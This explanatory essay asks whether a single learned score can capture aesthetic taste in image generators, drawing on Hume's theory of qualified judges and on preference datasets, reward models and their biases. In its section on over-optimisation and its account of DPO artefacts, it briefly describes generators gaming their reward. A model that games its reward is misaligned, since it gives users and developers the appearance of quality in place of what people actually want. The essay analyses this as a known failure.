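# Can a scalar training objective capture human taste in generative creative tools?

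## Taste, scalar scores and how generative tools are trained

Generative creative tools are programs that make images, text or designs from a prompt, usually a sentence or two in ordinary language. Developers build them in two broad phases, first training a model on a very large body of existing work until it can produce plausible results, then tuning it to produce more of what people prefer. Tuning needs a target that a computer can calculate. This is usually a scalar score, a single number for each output, so any two outputs can be ranked.

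People disagree about whether such a number can represent aesthetic judgement. Some think a single score shared by all users is enough, while others think each person needs their own. Still others think taste involves several criteria that should be kept separate, and some critics would rather not make taste a training target at all.

Suppose a designer asks an image tool for a poster for a small jazz festival. The tool returns a glossy saxophonist at sunset, which she rejects as a cliché. The second version misspells the festival's name. The third has everything she asked for but bores her. The fourth is rougher, with the lettering crowded into one corner, and she accepts it. What number, if any, could training have maximised so that the fourth poster came first? A score that predicted what most people like might well have been highest for the saxophonist. A score that measured agreement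 with her prompt would have been highest for the third version. A score that predicted her own choices could have done better, but only with a record of her earlier choices to learn from. She also might not have picked the fourth poster before seeing the other three and working out what she disliked about them.

### What counts as taste

Taste is the ability to judge aesthetic merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste* places the idea's great period in the eighteenth century. In the *Spectator* in 1712, the essayist Joseph Addison used the word for the mental faculty that tells faults from perfections in writing. He thought people are born with this faculty but must still cultivate it. The encyclopedia compares it to drinking whisky, which anyone can taste, though it may take years of practice to notice subtle differences between two glasses. If Addison was right,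 any large record of choices includes some by people who have cultivated their taste and some by people who have not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), which builds on Immanuel Kant's account, describes a judgement of taste as one that rests on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and that the person making it claims is correct. Merely liking something involves no such claim. If one person enjoys Canary wine and another does not, neither thinks the other is mistaken. But on this account, someone who gets no pleasure from Shakespeare's sonnets is in error, and what most people happen to like does not determine whether a judgement of taste is correct.

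The training data consist of people's choices. A click on one of two posters records what someone preferred, but not whether she would defend the choice to a colleague. A designer might well pick a poster she doesn't enjoy because it is right for a festival. A score fitted to clicks therefore mainly models preference, and it captures taste only as far as people choose with judgement.

*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes how the company Krea built its image generator. They are wary of the automatic aesthetic and quality scores that developers use to filter training images, because such a filter may classify a blurry picture as poor when the blur was a deliberate artistic choice.

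Taste also differs from obedience to the prompt. Krea (2026), announcing the same generator, separates what a user wants in an image from how she wants it to look, and claims that most models handle the first well but default to something polished and safe for the second. Krea is a company describing its competitors, but the distinction also appears in research data. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained a scoring model on people's choices between images and compared it with an older measure of how well an image matches its text. Their model often scored the better-looking image higher, sometimes even when that image followed the prompt less closely.

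A choice recorded without a reason does not separate these factors. The designer rejected the second poster for its spelling, but someone who later finds only "version four over version two" in the log cannot tell whether the designer objected to the spelling or the composition.

### From a pretrained generator to a reward model

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good poster. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is hard to define and measure in many applications, and that systems trained on hand-written rewards can exploit loopholes in them. Developers therefore try to derive the training target from people's judgements.

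The process starts with a pretrained generator. For images, this is typically a diffusion or flow-matching model, a network that turns random noise step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. It learns to do this from captioned images, and Lee and colleagues report that Krea used billions of them in its early training stages. Developers commonly add supervised fine-tuning, further training on a small set of chosen examples. Krea used a hand-curated collection of highly aesthetic images. The choice of pictures therefore brings somebody's taste into the model before anyone has compared two outputs.

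Developers then collect human comparisons of images. They could instead ask people to mark each image out of ten, but *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) notes that human judgements of images are often more reliable when people choose the better of two outputs. Kirstain and colleagues collected comparisons through a public web app that works much like the designer's session. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image replaces the rejected one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. In pilot runs, the researchers also tried showing four images at a time, and two images without a tie option, but two images with ties allowed gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters. The training set for their experiments held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Krea instead collected its human annotations in house, from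 people who knew the model's particular weaknesses.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes an output (and usually its prompt) and returns a scalar score meant to predict human judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues list practical reasons for training the reward model separately from the generator: developers can use ordinary supervised learning, they can test the reward model in isolation, and the generator can keep learning from outputs that nobody has labelled.

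### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model returns one number per output, whereas the data show only which of two outputs won. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give it in this form, for a prompt x and a score r:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

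The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two posters have the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring poster 73% of the time. A difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own, and a ranking of four posters does not show whether any of them is good. Differences also add up. If A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C and should beat it 88% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. A modest number of comparisons can therefore place a great many outputs. But this relies on a strong assumption, that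 people's preferences add up in the same way, and they do not always do so.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, it gives the actual choice a 73% chance, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point below, that chance falls to 27%, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training pushes the scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave the losing image, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so it corrects larger mistakes more strongly. Kirstain and colleagues use an equivalent loss that counts a tie as half a win for each image, which pulls the scores of tied images together.

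Lee and colleagues tried both a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each image, and a model that looks at two images together and picks the better one without scoring either. The second made better use of a language model's reasoning, but they kept the Bradley–Terry version because it offered the best balance of efficiency and quality for scoring images in bulk. That is a good engineering reason to use a scalar, but it is not evidence that taste itself is scalar.

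### Tuning the generator and selecting outputs

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of images that scored well. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which limits how far the tuned model moves from its starting point. Krea used a GRPO-style method, which generates several images per prompt and judges each against the others. Prompts whose images all scored about the same gave little to learn from, so Lee and colleagues removed them or gave them less weight.

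They also used separate rewards for prompt following, text rendering and structural faults, alongside a general aesthetic model that did the most to drive this stage. A misspelt festival name would lower a poster's text reward even if it didn't affect the aesthetic reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the generator on the comparisons themselves. It keeps the loss given above and puts this expression in place of the score:

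β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned generator produces output y for prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the generator before tuning, and β is a constant. An output's score measures how much more likely tuning has made it. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the same loss for image generators. So DPO also uses a scalar score. Raheja and Pochhi point out that it drops the reward model but keeps the step that converts pairwise choices into individual scores. An objection to scalar scores on principle therefore applies to both methods.

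The choice between DPO and reinforcement learning is mostly practical. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning scores fresh outputs as the generator changes. *Lens* (2026), a report on an image model, describes DPO-style methods as relatively simple and stable, but Lee and colleagues ran into a problem with them. Because the loss depends only on a difference, the generator can satisfy it by making both the winning and the losing image less likely, as long as the losing image's likelihood falls further. Lee and colleagues observed this, traced fine-grained visual artefacts to it, and changed the loss to limit it.

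A score can also guide a tool's output after training. The simplest method is to generate several candidates and show the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with candidates that differed in their starting noise and in small additions to the prompt, and human raters preferred the selected images to the unmodified model's at a win rate of 71.4%. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the starting noise to raise the score, without changing the generator. Such methods may reduce variety, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that changes to the sampling process can improve quality while reducing diversity.

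A tool with the right score could therefore have shown the designer her fourth poster first without further training, if the generator could make it, but finding that score is hard.

### Shared and conditioned scores

The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the output y. It is a shared score, meaning that every user who gives the same prompt and receives the same output gets the same number. A conditioned score is still one number per output, but it depends on further information, such as the user u in r(x, y, u), or both the user and the session history h in r(x, y, u, h).

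The objection to sharing one score across users is separate from the objection to scalar scores. If two designers disagree about a poster, no shared score can match both of them, but a score conditioned on the designer can. Bai and colleagues score every image on the same 50 visual dimensions, then compute each user's personal score as a weighted sum of the 50, with weights fitted to that user's past choices by the Bradley–Terry formula. For users with 31 to 60 comparisons to learn from, the personal scores predicted about 77% of held-out choices, while one set of weights for everybody predicted about 69%. Both methods use scalars, so the eight-point gap is evidence only against sharing a score. The remaining 23% is harder to interpret, since it could come from noise in people's choices, a poor set of dimensions, or preferences that fit no scale.

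Conditioning a score on more variables leaves fewer comparisons to fit it with, and the designer's session yields at most three (the fourth poster over each of the others). A score that depends on the whole session is also hard to refute, because its defender can attribute any change of mind to a change in h. No amount of conditioning lets a score represent cyclic preferences, as when the designer, at one moment and for one brief, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A score also cannot represent incomparability, where neither of two posters is better and they are not equally good either.

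### The claims inside the question

The question of whether a scalar objective can capture taste involves at least five claims, and two people who answer "no" may be rejecting different ones. A single shared score is enough only if all five are true.

1. A person's preferences can be ordered on one scale. The designer's posters would then form a ranking without circles or gaps. People who want several criteria dispute this, since a poster can win on lettering and lose on colour with no fixed rate of exchange between the two. Raheja and Pochhi note that human preferences do run in circles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that there may be no right answer when someone asks us to compare two very different things.

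2. One scale serves everyone. Those who want a score for each person deny this, and they can accept the claim about ordering without reservation. For them the designer has a perfectly good ranking that happens to be hers.

3. Finite feedback is enough to learn the scale. A reward model sees a limited set of comparisons and must then score outputs unlike any in that set. Raheja and Pochhi add a result about mixed groups of raters: pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the different kinds of preference within the group. This makes trouble for a shared score, which has plenty of data from people who disagree. It makes a different sort of trouble for personal scores, where the data come from one person and there are few of them, and a defender of the shared score can fairly press the point.

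4. The scale stays accurate while a system maximises it. Critics who would keep taste out of the training target concentrate on this claim. They can grant that a score predicts choices well and still expect over-optimisation, in which training raises the learned score until the outputs people actually prefer become rarer. The worry is not confined to opponents of the method. *Lens*, which uses reinforcement learning itself, warns that poorly designed rewards can lead to such reward hacking and to reduced diversity, and it adopts a rubric, a written list of separate criteria, in response.

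5. The scale stays valid through a session. Kirstain and colleagues remark that their users start with an idea that may be incomplete and a prompt that may lack details. If the designer's idea takes shape while she rejects posters, a score that fitted her at the first version may no longer fit her at the fourth. Critics of taste as a target take this as a reason to leave the judging to her. Supporters of personal scores have a reply available, which is to add the session's history to the information that the score depends on, though they then have to learn the effect of that history from a handful of choices.

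## The view that one learned score can capture taste

People who think a shared score is enough accept all five claims as true, or close enough to true for practical use. They start from the fact that aesthetic judgements follow patterns. Two strangers shown a competent poster and a botched one will nearly always pick the same one. A designer can often point out what is wrong with a client's layout and fix it, and the client then sees the problem too. People who hold this view expect networks to learn these patterns from examples, just as networks learned to recognise cats.

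On this view, a score that ranks the saxophonist at sunset above the designer's fourth poster was trained on judgements from the wrong people, or from too few people. Unlike casual raters, the designer has seen the same saxophonist on fifty other posters. The remedy is to keep collecting judgements from people who know the field. Holders of the view can accept that people disagree, but they attribute much of the disagreement to haste, inexperience and not knowing what a picture is for, all of which a developer can reduce. The view is seriously challenged only if good judges who are well informed and take their time still disagree a lot.

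### Hume's qualified judges

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) makes the classic case for trusting good judges. Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a quality in things, which seems to make everyone's taste equally good. But he argues that people abandon that principle as soon as they compare actual works. He thinks anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as foolish as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

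Hume's solution is that some qualities in objects naturally tend to please or displease people, and that people differ in how well they detect those qualities. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a hint of iron. The onlookers laugh at both, until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

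Hume sets five conditions for a qualified judge:

- Delicacy: she notices every quality that pleases or displeases, even when it is faint or mixed with others.
- Practice: she has long experience of the art in question, and she goes back to an important work more than once. First impressions are hurried, and some showy beauties please at first and then pall.
- Comparison: she has seen enough work of different kinds and degrees of merit to know how much praise each deserves.
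- Freedom from prejudice: she sets her own circumstances aside and takes up the point of view of the audience the work was made for.
- Good sense: she can see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose.

For Hume, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. He thinks they are rare even in the most polished ages, so a poll of the general public would not find the standard. A developer could use Hume's list to recruit judges, and the reward model would take the place of their joint verdict.

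The usual objection is that the argument is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, quoted by Windsor (2023) in *Not Circular*, good art is what good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve good art. Kivy thought the circle could be broken, because one can check a person's good sense and fairness without mentioning art, and can infer delicacy of taste from general emotional sensitivity. Windsor accepts the point about good sense and fairness but rejects the one about delicacy. Hume recommends cultivating taste as a remedy for people whom life's ups and downs affect too strongly, which suggests that such people don't already have it.

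Two other defences concede more. Jeffrey Wieand argues that the circle only affects our knowledge, since the verdicts of true judges might settle what is beautiful even if we have no good way of finding the judges. Windsor replies that this leaves us with no reason to believe in the standard. James Noxon accepts the circle as a fact of history, since connoisseurs preserve the great works and then prove themselves by appreciating them. But that explains how reputations form without showing that some people's taste is better than others', as Hume wanted to do.

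Windsor thinks Hume avoids circularity by using the test of time to identify some good works without relying on critics. Homer, for example, pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London. We can draw rough rules about what pleases from such works, then test whether a critic notices the same merits and faults when they are less pronounced in other works. In Windsor's example, a visitor to the National Gallery notices that one hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large, and a companion who had missed it has some reason to defer to her.

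This works only if survival is good evidence of merit, and Windsor admits that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and was not rediscovered until the early twentieth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* adds that more recent commentators tend to see a regress where earlier ones saw a circle, because somebody still has to decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough or her comparisons the right ones. Hume raised this worry himself and answered that whether someone has good sense and a fair mind is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other.

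Developers can't apply the test of time directly to new images, so in practice they choose judges by their credentials or by how closely they agree with other judges.

### Building the image scores

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, trained its first aesthetic predictor on 4,000 images that people had rated from 0 to 10 for how good they looked. The predictor is a linear model, a weighted sum of the numbers that CLIP (a network that matches pictures to text) produces for an image. For the second version, LAION used three larger sets of ratings, including one of 250,000 photographs from the website dpchallenge.com. It also tried more complex networks, some of which fitted the ratings slightly better, but kept the linear model because its rankings looked best "in our subjective view". The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used the predictor to filter their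 training images.

The next scores were trained on comparisons of images made from the same prompt. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired raters through a data-annotation company. The raters marked each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt by preference, producing 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues trained their score, PickScore, on the choices of the web app's users, who judged images made from their own prompts. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 choices from a team of contractors to train HPSv2.

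All three papers use the word "expert", but none uses it for anything like Hume's judge. Xu and colleagues use it for the annotation company's raters, most of whom had at least a college-level education. Kirstain and colleagues use it for their own friends and colleagues, whom they asked to predict the users' choices. Wu and colleagues list their raters as experts in a table but elsewhere describe them as average annotators without training in art appreciation.

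*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The team asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs of images, then admitted only raters who answered correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 of these raters judged each pair in the main dataset. For training, the team kept only the pairs on which the raters' verdict had a confidence above 95%, and added choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made for themselves. The model still ranks images by a single number, but the team changed the Bradley–Terry loss so that it learns a mean and a spread for each image's score, which lets it treat some comparisons as less certain than others.

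Of Hume's conditions, the procedure easily meets comparison and practice but has more difficulty with delicacy. The screening test rewards agreement with the artists' verdicts, and the main dataset rewards agreement with other raters, so if two raters out of nineteen notice a fault that the rest have missed, as Hume's two wine tasters did, the label goes against them. Raters also have very little time for second thoughts. In two sample tasks that Ma and colleagues print, raters took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds per pair, and the fastest answered one of them in under a second. At that speed, a rater would have trouble telling a poster that stays appealing from one that only catches the eye at first.

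### How well the scores predict people's choices

Ma and colleagues tested the scores on held-out comparisons from four datasets, including HPDv2 and HPDv3, which were used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3 respectively. Each figure is the percentage of human choices that the score predicted.

| Test data | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward data | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
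| Pick-a-Pic data | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPDv2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| HPDv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

Guessing earns 56.8% on the Pick-a-Pic data, because Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when either the guess or the answer is a tie. The LAION predictor therefore did no better than chance there. PickScore scored 70.5% and the human "experts" scored 68.0%, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman performance, though they note that the humans did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The test also had only 500 examples, so a gap of 2.5 points could easily be luck.

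HPSv3 did best on every dataset in the table, but its training data came from all four sources, including 350,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward. Its lead on HPDv3 supports part of the "more data" argument. Ma and colleagues found that the same network reached between 63% and 67% on HPDv3 when trained only on older datasets, and that the older CLIP network reached 63.5% when trained on their new data. Reaching 76.9% required both the new data and the larger network.

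More data of the same kind improved accuracy much less. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.1%. Two years later HPSv3, with a far larger network and about ten times as many comparisons, added only 1.7 points on the same test.

One possible reason is that there was little left to predict. Two of Xu and colleagues' raters agreed with each other on 65.3% of comparisons, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%. People often treat such figures as a ceiling for any shared score, but the relation is looser than that. Suppose a share m of raters prefers the more popular of two images. A score that always picks the popular image will match a random rater with probability m, and no shared score can do better. Two random raters agree if both choose the popular image or both choose the other one, so

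agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of images, agreement of 65.3% would mean a split of about 78 to 22, and a perfect shared score would be right 78% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on 31% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would still be 65.3%, but a perfect shared score would be right only 65.3% of the time. The true ceiling lies somewhere between these two figures, so ImageReward's 65.1% could be almost perfect or 13 points short. Xu and colleagues also drew their test from raters who agreed more with the researchers, which may have raised the ceiling somewhat. The small gain since then suggests that the ceiling is near the lower figure, but doesn't settle the matter.

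The ceiling also depends on which images people compare. Wu and colleagues found agreement of 93.1% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. Agreement fell to 65.2% when the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the closely related version 1.4. This probably explains why even the LAION predictor scores well on HPDv2, where many pairs compare a strong generator with a weak one. That score is less encouraging for the designer, because her tool will offer her four posters from the same generator.

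*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at near-ties in the Pick-a-Pic data, grouping the votes by prompt and by the pair of generators compared. The median margin among these near-ties was 0.045, so raters preferred one side by about 54.5% to 45.5%. By the standard sample-size formula, establishing a preference that slight with reasonable confidence takes nearly a thousand votes, and no image dataset has close to that many for a single pair.

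A near-tie can mean that each rater is close to indifferent, or that half of them strongly prefer one poster and half strongly prefer the other. Defenders of the shared score can reply that near-ties don't matter much, because people who barely prefer one poster lose almost nothing when a tool shows them the other, but this holds only in the first case. Ma and colleagues dropped the pairs on which raters disagreed, which made their data cleaner but also removed most of the evidence that would tell the two cases apart.

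The scores are much better at ranking generators than at ranking pictures, since errors on individual images tend to cancel out over many prompts. The correlation with the human ranking of generators was 0.94 for HPSv3 and 0.76 for the LAION predictor, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company choosing between two generators can therefore give such a score real weight, but the averaging doesn't help the designer, who is choosing between two posters.

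Hume expected even good judges to disagree sometimes. Once prejudice and inexperience are removed, he says, two sources of difference remain: people's temperaments, and the manners of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken. Hume calls such preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them. Scholars disagree about how far this goes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy some read his true critics as ideal figures who never differ. On the plainer reading, good judges can differ, so a shared score could rank Milton above Ogilby but couldn't settle a reader's choice between Ovid and Horace. It is unknown how much of the disagreement in the image data is innocent in this sense, because a record of votes doesn't separate innocent differences from carelessness.

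### Companies that sell expert taste

By 2026 several companies were selling expert judgement to AI developers. The best-known advocate is Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, which supplies human feedback to the leading laboratories. "It is inevitable that we will get models with taste very soon," he said in Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*. He argues from patterns, saying that creativity and serendipity looked uniquely human, but models get better at them every few months. Chen has an interest in people believing this forecast because his company sells the expert feedback it calls for.

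Surge also collects judgments of poetry. It employs poets and other published writers to read two AI-generated poems side by side, rate them and comment on them, and the developer uses their verdicts to tune the model. Unlike most of the image raters, these judges have practice in the art they are judging, and their comments record some of the reasons for their choices, which a click alone would not. But Chen doesn't report how often a score trained on one group of poets predicts the choices of another, so readers can't tell whether the poets share a standard or the model has learned the habits of one panel.

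"What it comes down to is the taste of the humans," says Nick Heiner, who runs Surge's reinforcement-learning environments, and he includes the people who manage the data as well as the experts. The company decides whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, whose votes count for more, and which reviewers to demote. Image datasets also depend on such choices. Xu and colleagues asked their raters to mark harmlessness before ranking, while Ma and colleagues told theirs to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics and not to judge only by the match with the prompt, so a score trained on either set partly reflects those instructions. More careful wording might not help much, since Hume observed that critics all praise elegance but mean different things by it.

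Chen could accept all this and still say, as Hume did, that some panels are better than others. But he would then need to show which panel is better without relying on another panel, which is the same regress. Ben Huffman, whose company Contra sells feedback from working creatives to the same market, doubts that the project can succeed. He told Fast Company that preference data can improve a model's output but will never make it truly tasteful, and that creative work will still need people. Contra also hires people out, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

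Taste Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $18.5 million on the premise that taste is a form of pattern recognition. According to the Greek business site Newmoney.gr, the company breaks designs down into measurable parts such as typography, colour, motion and proportion, and pays about 1,000 creative professionals, whom it calls Tastemakers, to score and assess work. It reports tens of millions of dollars in revenue, which shows that developers want the data but not that the scores are right. Its management says it wants tools that reflect the real variety of taste. Its first commercial product fits that aim better than it fits the idea of a single standard, because it lets each company set its own brand's aesthetic rules and then holds generated material to them.

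## The view that each person needs a separate score

Supporters of personal scores agree that one person's preferences can form a ranking but deny that a single ranking can serve everyone. If the designer finds the saxophonist at sunset dull and her client loves it, supporters think neither is wrong, so they don't expect better judges or more votes to remove the disagreement. They propose a conditioned score, which can rate the same poster differently for the designer and for her client.

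This view assumes that people's disagreements reflect lasting differences in taste, not just careless clicking. It also assumes that a tool can learn someone's taste from the few choices she is willing to make. There is fairly good evidence that lasting differences exist, but the evidence that a tool can learn them quickly is mixed.

### What averaging does to two tastes

Krea argued against averaging people's tastes in 2025, when it released an image model called FLUX.1 Krea. It described one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a model to either user's choices alone, but a model tuned to both would learn a blend too unfocused to please either. Krea limited the argument to taste. It thought large, varied datasets did help with anatomy, text rendering and prompt following, where there is a right answer.

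Suppose the fashion lover scores a fashion photograph 3, a glossy compromise 2 and a minimalist drawing 0, while the other user scores the drawing 3, the compromise 2 and the photograph 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fashion lover picks the photograph over the compromise 73% of the time, and the other user does so 12% of the time. If a developer pools equal numbers of choices from each user, the compromise beats the photograph 57.5% of the time and, by symmetry, beats the drawing equally often. The shared score therefore ranks the compromise first, although it is neither user's favourite.

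If both users instead score the compromise at 1, the photograph and the drawing tie for first place. A tool that shows everyone the same winner then has to give one user the picture she likes least.

Whether a compromise is a problem depends on what the picture is for. Two people working separately can each have their favourite, but both will see a festival poster, so a compromise that each scores at 2 is a sensible choice for it. A designer working for the public may want a score that predicts her audience's taste rather than her own.

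Krea's own remedy was to curate its training data rather than give each person a separate score. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team got better results from carefully curated sets of under a million images than from larger sets of mixed quality. It also found that public preference datasets tended to bring in symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. Black Forest Labs (BFL), which developed the model with Krea, calls it "opinionated" in BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*. An opinionated model replaces the average taste with a chosen one, but all its users still get the same one.

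BFL also reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests. Those tests pool people's votes, so they suggest that a well-chosen taste can please many people. That supports Hume's side at least as much as the case for personal scores. Weights & Biases lists models fitted to individual users as one of Krea's longer-term aims.

### How much people agree

Psychologists have tried to measure how much of taste people share. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* sets out the reasoning. If beauty depended on objective features of things, people would agree closely about it, and if it depended on each person's own history, they would agree rather little. Neither account seems entirely right, so the psychologist Hönekopp introduced a way to estimate the proportions of each. Methods of this kind treat a rating as a sum:

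rating = overall average + image effect + rater effect + private taste + noise

The image effect represents shared taste, measured by how far above or below the average people in general rate an image. The rater effect reflects how generous someone is with marks, which doesn't change her ranking of the images. Private taste is how much more or less she likes a particular image than the other terms predict. Researchers then compare how much each term varies. If the image effects and private taste each have a variance of 4, taste in that set of images is half shared and half private.

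If each person rates each image only once, researchers can't distinguish an unusual preference from a mistaken rating. If this noise has a variance of 2, private taste seems to have a variance of 6, or 60% of the total, when its true share is half. To separate private taste from noise, researchers have to ask people to rate the same images again.

*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* also uses a simpler measure, called mean-minus-one, which correlates each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. With many raters, the square of this correlation is roughly the share of variance in a typical person's ratings that shared taste accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 means about a quarter.

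How much people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* notes that agreement tends to be high for faces and natural landscapes and much lower for abstract images. *Experiencing beauty in everyday life* draws a similar contrast between natural things such as faces and human-made things such as art. One suggested explanation is that people evolved to find symmetrical faces attractive because symmetry might be a sign of good genes, while no equally obvious pressure would make them agree about paintings.

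The contrast does not always hold, because listeners' tastes in voices were highly individual even though a voice is about as natural as a face. The study of voices used recordings of 22 classically trained women, who sang melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias and also read the lyrics aloud.

These findings suggest that a personal score is more useful for posters than for portraits. But the split also depends on which images the researchers choose. Adding some badly botched images to a set makes the image effects vary more, because nearly everyone dislikes the same failures. If the variance of the image effects rises from 4 to 12 while that of private taste stays at 4, the private share falls from a half to a quarter. For the same reason, raters of generated images agreed much more when one of the two images came from a far weaker generator. No single percentage can therefore describe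 taste in general. The designer needs the figure for posters that the same tool made from the same prompt, where the private share is probably larger than in a random sample of images from the web.

### Whose taste the shared scores contain

An average also depends on whose choices go into it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined this in the LAION predictor, the linear model that helped select Stable Diffusion's training images. They studied what the predictor rated highly, then used LAION's public posts, code and videos to trace how it was developed.

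They took about 1.2 billion captioned web images that had scored at least 4.5 and compared the captions of those above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Captions that mentioned women appeared above the cut-off more often than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people appeared there less often. The high-scoring set had 15,706 captions matching "woman" or "women", 102 matching "gay" or "gays", and none matching "non-binary".

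Captions are only a rough guide to what pictures show. Those that mentioned Asian or African people also did better than those that mentioned Europeans, but Taylor and colleagues think this may only be because people seldom write "white" or "European" when they describe a picture of a white person.

Next they scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, of which 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the art of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, in which everyone's art is judged by western taste.

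A second possible explanation for much of the gap is that the predictor prefers flat pictures to photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues partly accept. In the museum's European sculpture and decorative arts department, one image out of 37,709 scored above the cut-off, and the median score was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Such a preference could still shut out cultures whose best-known art is not flat.

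Their results for WikiArt, an online collection of mostly western, mostly modern art, are easier to interpret. The predictor gave scores of 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both painters of realistic city scenes. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of 479 works by Dalí scored that high. Picasso should do at least as well as Cortès by the test of time that Hume relied on. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures something closer to photorealism than to general aesthetic quality.

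About 60% of the training images for LAION's predictor came from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography competition. Another 34% came from a project in which AI enthusiasts generated and rated pictures, where the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and used his own taste to decide how much weight to give each dataset.

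Averaging also discarded some useful information. The researchers who first compiled the competition photographs kept the spread of votes for each one, and found that photographs with an unusually wide spread tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor learned only the mean, so it could not distinguish a photograph that divided the voters from one that everybody found mediocre.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined the effects of using such scores to improve pictures. They adjusted the starting noise in three image generators to raise each picture's score. One test used prompts that specified a person's race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Raising PickScore, which was trained on the web app's votes, increased the share of images that a classifier labelled as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and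 7 for men.

In another test they started from noise that produced, say, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", then raised the image's score. The prompt did not mention race, so raising a neutral measure of quality should not change it. But raising the HPSv2 score turned 89.2% of the non-white subjects white, according to the team's classifier, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for the text-matching network CLIP.

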